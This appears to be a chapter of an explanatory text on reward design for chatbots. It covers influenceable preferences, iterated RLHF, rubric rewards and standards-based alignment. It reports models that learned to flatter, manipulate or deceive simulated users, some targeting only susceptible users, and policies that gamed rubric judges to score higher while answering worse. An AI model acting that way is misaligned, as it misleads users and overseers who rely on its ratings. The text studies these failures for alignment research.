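In the cases so far, people's preferences stayed fixed while the chatbot exploited or failed to satisfy them. Lambert argued in Interconnects that because preferences shift, a system that models them "is always behind". If something outside the system causes the shift, as when a new parent starts wanting shorter answers, the only problem is delay. The problem is harder when the system itself causes the shift.

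*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this by replacing the single reward function with a family of them, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for what the person wants at the time. The same action can then be good under one $\theta$ and bad under another, and the system's actions can change $\theta$.

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot two drafts of her novel, a month apart. Each time, it can flatter her, mix praise with suggestions, or criticize the draft severely. If it flatters her the first time, she gets used to praise and wants more of it. Otherwise her preferences don't change. We can also ask what she would want if she had seen how each kind of comment affected her writing.

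| Value of a comment | Flattering | Mixed | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her earlier preferences | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| By her preferences after flattery | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| By her informed preferences | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The chatbot could use her earlier preferences to judge both comments, or the preferences she ends up with. It could use her informed preferences, or judge each comment by what she wants when she reads it. For the three policies that repeat one kind of comment, the totals are:

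| Policy | Earlier | Later | Informed | At the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter twice | 14 | 20 | 0 | 17 |
| Mixed twice | 16 | 16 | 10 | 16 |
| Critical twice | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

No policy that switches between comments beats the best total in any column. Mixed comments are optimal under her earlier preferences, flattery under her later ones and criticism under her informed ones. However many of her choices we observe, they don't determine which column to use. Her preference for the mixed comment at the start was as sincere as her preference for flattery at the end.

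Each option has a drawback. Using earlier preferences would forbid a maths tutor from teaching a reluctant pupil to enjoy maths, or at least give the tutor no credit for it. Using later preferences would reward a system for making people easy to please. Informed preferences sound best, but nobody can observe them, so somebody has to guess them. A ban on all influence would rule out almost any useful conversation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

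The last column matters for OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A chatbot that considers one comment at a time gives the mixed comment, which scores 8, while flattery scores 7. A chatbot that maximises her total satisfaction over both drafts flatters her, because it loses 1 point now but gains 2 later. Looking further ahead can make the problem worse, unless the developer also decides which changes in a person's wishes should count. OpenAI doesn't explain in its posts how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

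Short-sighted training isn't safe either. If flattery had scored 8.1 at the start, a chatbot that considered one comment at a time would have chosen it, and she would then have approved of the choice under her new preferences.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of incentive in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive the users to get better ratings. When only a small share of users were susceptible, models could learn to target them and behave normally with everyone else, which would be hard to detect from average ratings. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation and deception, but not how often it does.

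### Would fresh comparisons help?

A developer could respond by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues recommended. This helps when the reward model predicts people's preferences incorrectly, because raters can reject the answers it scores too highly.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the preferences treated as ground truth, although the gains got smaller. Starting each round from the original model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had been over-optimised in that round.

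That experiment kept the preferences it treated as true fixed, so it tests whether new data correct a reward model's errors, not what happens when people's preferences change. In our example, under the Bradley–Terry model, the novelist at first picks the mixed comment over the flattering one 73% of the time. After a flattering comment, she picks the flattering one 99.9% of the time. A reward model trained on her latest choices would predict them almost perfectly and reward further flattery.

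New comparisons can't correct errors that raters don't notice, either. In Wen and colleagues' study, people judging new outputs accepted more wrong answers from the model after training than before. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. More time or better tools for the raters might prevent this.

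Whom the developer asks also matters. Contractors who have never used the chatbot haven't grown used to its praise, so their choices would be a check on the novelist's. But they don't know what she is trying to write, and if they disagree with her, the developer can't tell whether the chatbot has changed her taste or her taste was already different. Comparing her choices with those of similar people who never used the chatbot would help to separate the two, though the developer would still have to decide whether any change was for the better.

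A developer who keeps the old reward model is still deciding which preferences the system should follow, because freezing the model holds the system to people's earlier ones. If the developer keeps retraining the model on users' choices, the system follows their current preferences, including any it helped to create.

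## Written rubrics as the source of reward

A developer can write down what people want as a rubric, a list of criteria such as "states the correct dose" or "has a sympathetic tone", instead of inferring it from their choices. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, because a program can't test for sympathy the way it can test code. Researchers first used rubrics to evaluate models and later as rewards in training.

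### From a checklist to a score

For each prompt, someone writes criteria and gives each a weight $w_j$. The policy writes a response $y$, and the judge returns $c_j(y) = 1$ if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a user asks how to take a medicine, and the criteria are accuracy, clarity and tone. Answer A is accurate but confusing and curt, while answer B is clear and friendly but wrong. If the weights are 3, 1 and 1, A scores 3/5 and B scores 2/5, but if the weights are equal, A scores 1/3 and B scores 2/3. A scores higher only if accuracy weighs more than clarity and tone combined.

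An answer that met all three criteria would score 1 whatever the weights, so the weights affect which answer is best only if the policy can't produce such an answer. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score also has a meaningful zero, which an answer gets if it meets none of the criteria.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Other language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

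They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. Compared with training on ratings made without a rubric, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test. But with this method the criteria are weighted inside the judge, where nobody can inspect the weighting.

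A smaller experiment, trained on HealthBench prompts, compared several sources of reward:

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. Removing the importance labels from the rubrics changed the score only from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights may matter less in practice than they do for answers A and B.

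### What the written rule settles

A rubric with eight yes-or-no criteria can produce at most 256 different scores, so if the judge is consistent, some answer has the highest score even without a limit on length. Usually many answers tie for that score. If a 200-word answer and a 2,000-word answer both meet every criterion, both score 1. The details of training then determine which one the model learns to write, as they did for the robot with 20 equally short routes to its charger.

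The reward formula also determines how much each prompt counts, which comparisons did not. Because it divides by the total weight, a perfect spreadsheet formula and a perfect condolence note both receive a reward of 1. A developer who thinks the note matters more could multiply its reward by ten, but this would have no effect under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and divides the differences in their rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards, so the factor of ten cancels.

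A rubric that adds up weighted criteria can't represent every preference. Clarity makes an accurate answer better, but it may make a wrong answer worse, because more people will believe it, and the sum rewards clarity equally in both. The developer could give clarity a negative weight and add a larger positive weight for being both accurate and clear, but she would have to think of this in advance. And since a rubric gives each answer one score, it can't reproduce majority preferences that form a cycle, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

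Under one of Gunjal and colleagues' published rubrics, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. The question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. With the researchers' weights, an answer that named the wrong solvent but met every other criterion would score 81%. One that named the right solvent, explained why and avoided the listed pitfall, but added nothing else, would score 55%. The rubric also gives 13% of the total for explaining "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers that the model copied from the question.

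Anyone can find such faults by reading the rubric, which is an advantage over a reward model. But the written rule covers only the last step of the calculation. Before that step, the judge classifies a note's tone as sympathetic or not. The judge is a language model trained on human writing and feedback to predict what people tend to call sympathetic, so it is still a learned model of human assessment, and an optimiser can exploit its mistakes.

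### Training against the judge

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and in their main HealthBench evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would still have scored well. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a second judge to check for this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's responses to a separate set of difficult HealthBench prompts.

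Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions the stronger judge's score fell more, from 67.5% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring some criteria, chosen at random, at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. With about half the criteria removed, the average science score over the last 200 steps was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. The peak scores were much closer, at 69.8% and 67.5% respectively, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained less from the method.

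Such a decline could occur because the judge applies the rubric wrongly or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with a weak judge and a strong one, and had three leading models check the verdicts. The table shows how often all three checkers rejected a criterion that the judge had newly marked as met.

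| Judge in training | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

The strong judge greatly reduced the first fault but couldn't correct flaws in the rubric itself. Three checkers compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

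About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can mislead or ramble. The checkers are also models, and they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. That doesn't establish that experts would agree with the checkers' scores for overall quality.

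### When easy points replace the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of them was not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

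The researchers measured the incentive before training the model by editing its answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Their full method also adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

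Someone also has to choose how to group the criteria. In our example, suppose an answer earns credit for accuracy and clarity only if it meets both, with a combined weight of 4, and tone has a weight of 1. Answer A then scores 0 and answer B scores 1/5, so the wrong answer wins, although the individual weights are still 3, 1 and 1.

The damage isn't universal. In the same study, judges who compared creative writing without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation to rewards that fail to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones, and reports that rubrics designed to make this distinction substantially reduce the problem. So a rubric can be a better proxy than a reward model, but how much better depends on which criteria its writers thought to include.

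A rubric is as stable as any other written objective, but as the policy changes, it produces kinds of answers that the rubric's writers didn't foresee. Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that update the rubric during training by comparing pairs of responses, which brings comparisons back into the process.

### Standards in place of preferences

In these experiments the rubric stands in for what people would think of an answer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the standards should be the target, and that preferences are only evidence about them. This would change common practice, since *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most don't define human values and rely on preferences instead.

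Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first argue that a labeller who picks the response that better follows the instructions is judging how good it is as a response, which may have little to do with what she wants for herself. They conclude that RLHF already trains systems towards standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, even though developers describe it as matching preferences.

They also argue that preferences are a poor target, because people's preferences change, are sometimes incomplete, and can be unacceptable. They propose that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, such as by leaving a hard choice to the user instead of pretending to know which option is best, and by refusing to help them hurt someone.

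The people affected by a system should negotiate these standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted stories. Adding up users' preferences would favour allowing this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. One justification is that respecting people means taking their claims to their own work seriously, even when a majority would benefit from ignoring those claims.

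A standard could also help with the novelist whose earlier, later and informed preferences each favoured a different kind of comment. People could agree that a good editor points out serious faults and isn't cruel, without deciding which of her preferences counts. Many different comments would meet that standard, and any one of them would be enough, so the system needn't maximise anyone's preferences or anything else. A rubric reward gives the system something to maximise again, because it rises with each further criterion the answer meets, even when the answer is already good enough.

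Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward function can still work for a limited task such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort.

### Where preferences return

People choosing a standard will presumably favour the one they prefer. Readers and copyright holders, for example, want different rules. Someone has to decide who takes part and what happens if they can't agree. This is the same problem of choosing an aggregation rule that arises when combining raters' choices.

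Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow standards people *would* agree to, and that agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on a ranking of every outcome. The second point is plausible, but nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement, so a developer would have to predict it from what people say and do. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) accepts that systems with limited resources would have to approximate the ideal agreement, using what the paper calls "proxy-alignment targets". An optimiser could exploit these targets like any other proxy.

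Applying a standard to a new case also takes judgement. "Respect the user's autonomy" doesn't settle how hard a chatbot should press someone to see a doctor. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a developer's written principles, which it has to interpret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves propose training assistants on human judgements of good assistance, and name a form of RLHF among the methods that already do so. A developer who did this might collect the same comparisons and fit the same kind of reward model, with the same gaps in the data and risk of over-optimisation.

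This reply is more convincing about the method than about the target. A referee needs judgement to decide whether a tackle was a foul, and she can get it wrong even if the whole crowd likes her decision. If the target for GPT-4o had been whatever users preferred at the time, their approval in the A/B test would have counted as success, but by the standard of a good assistant, the flattery was a fault however many people liked it. Developers who accept that standard have a reason to ask raters which answer a good adviser would give instead of which answer they like. A rater who can't tell that an answer is false may still choose it.
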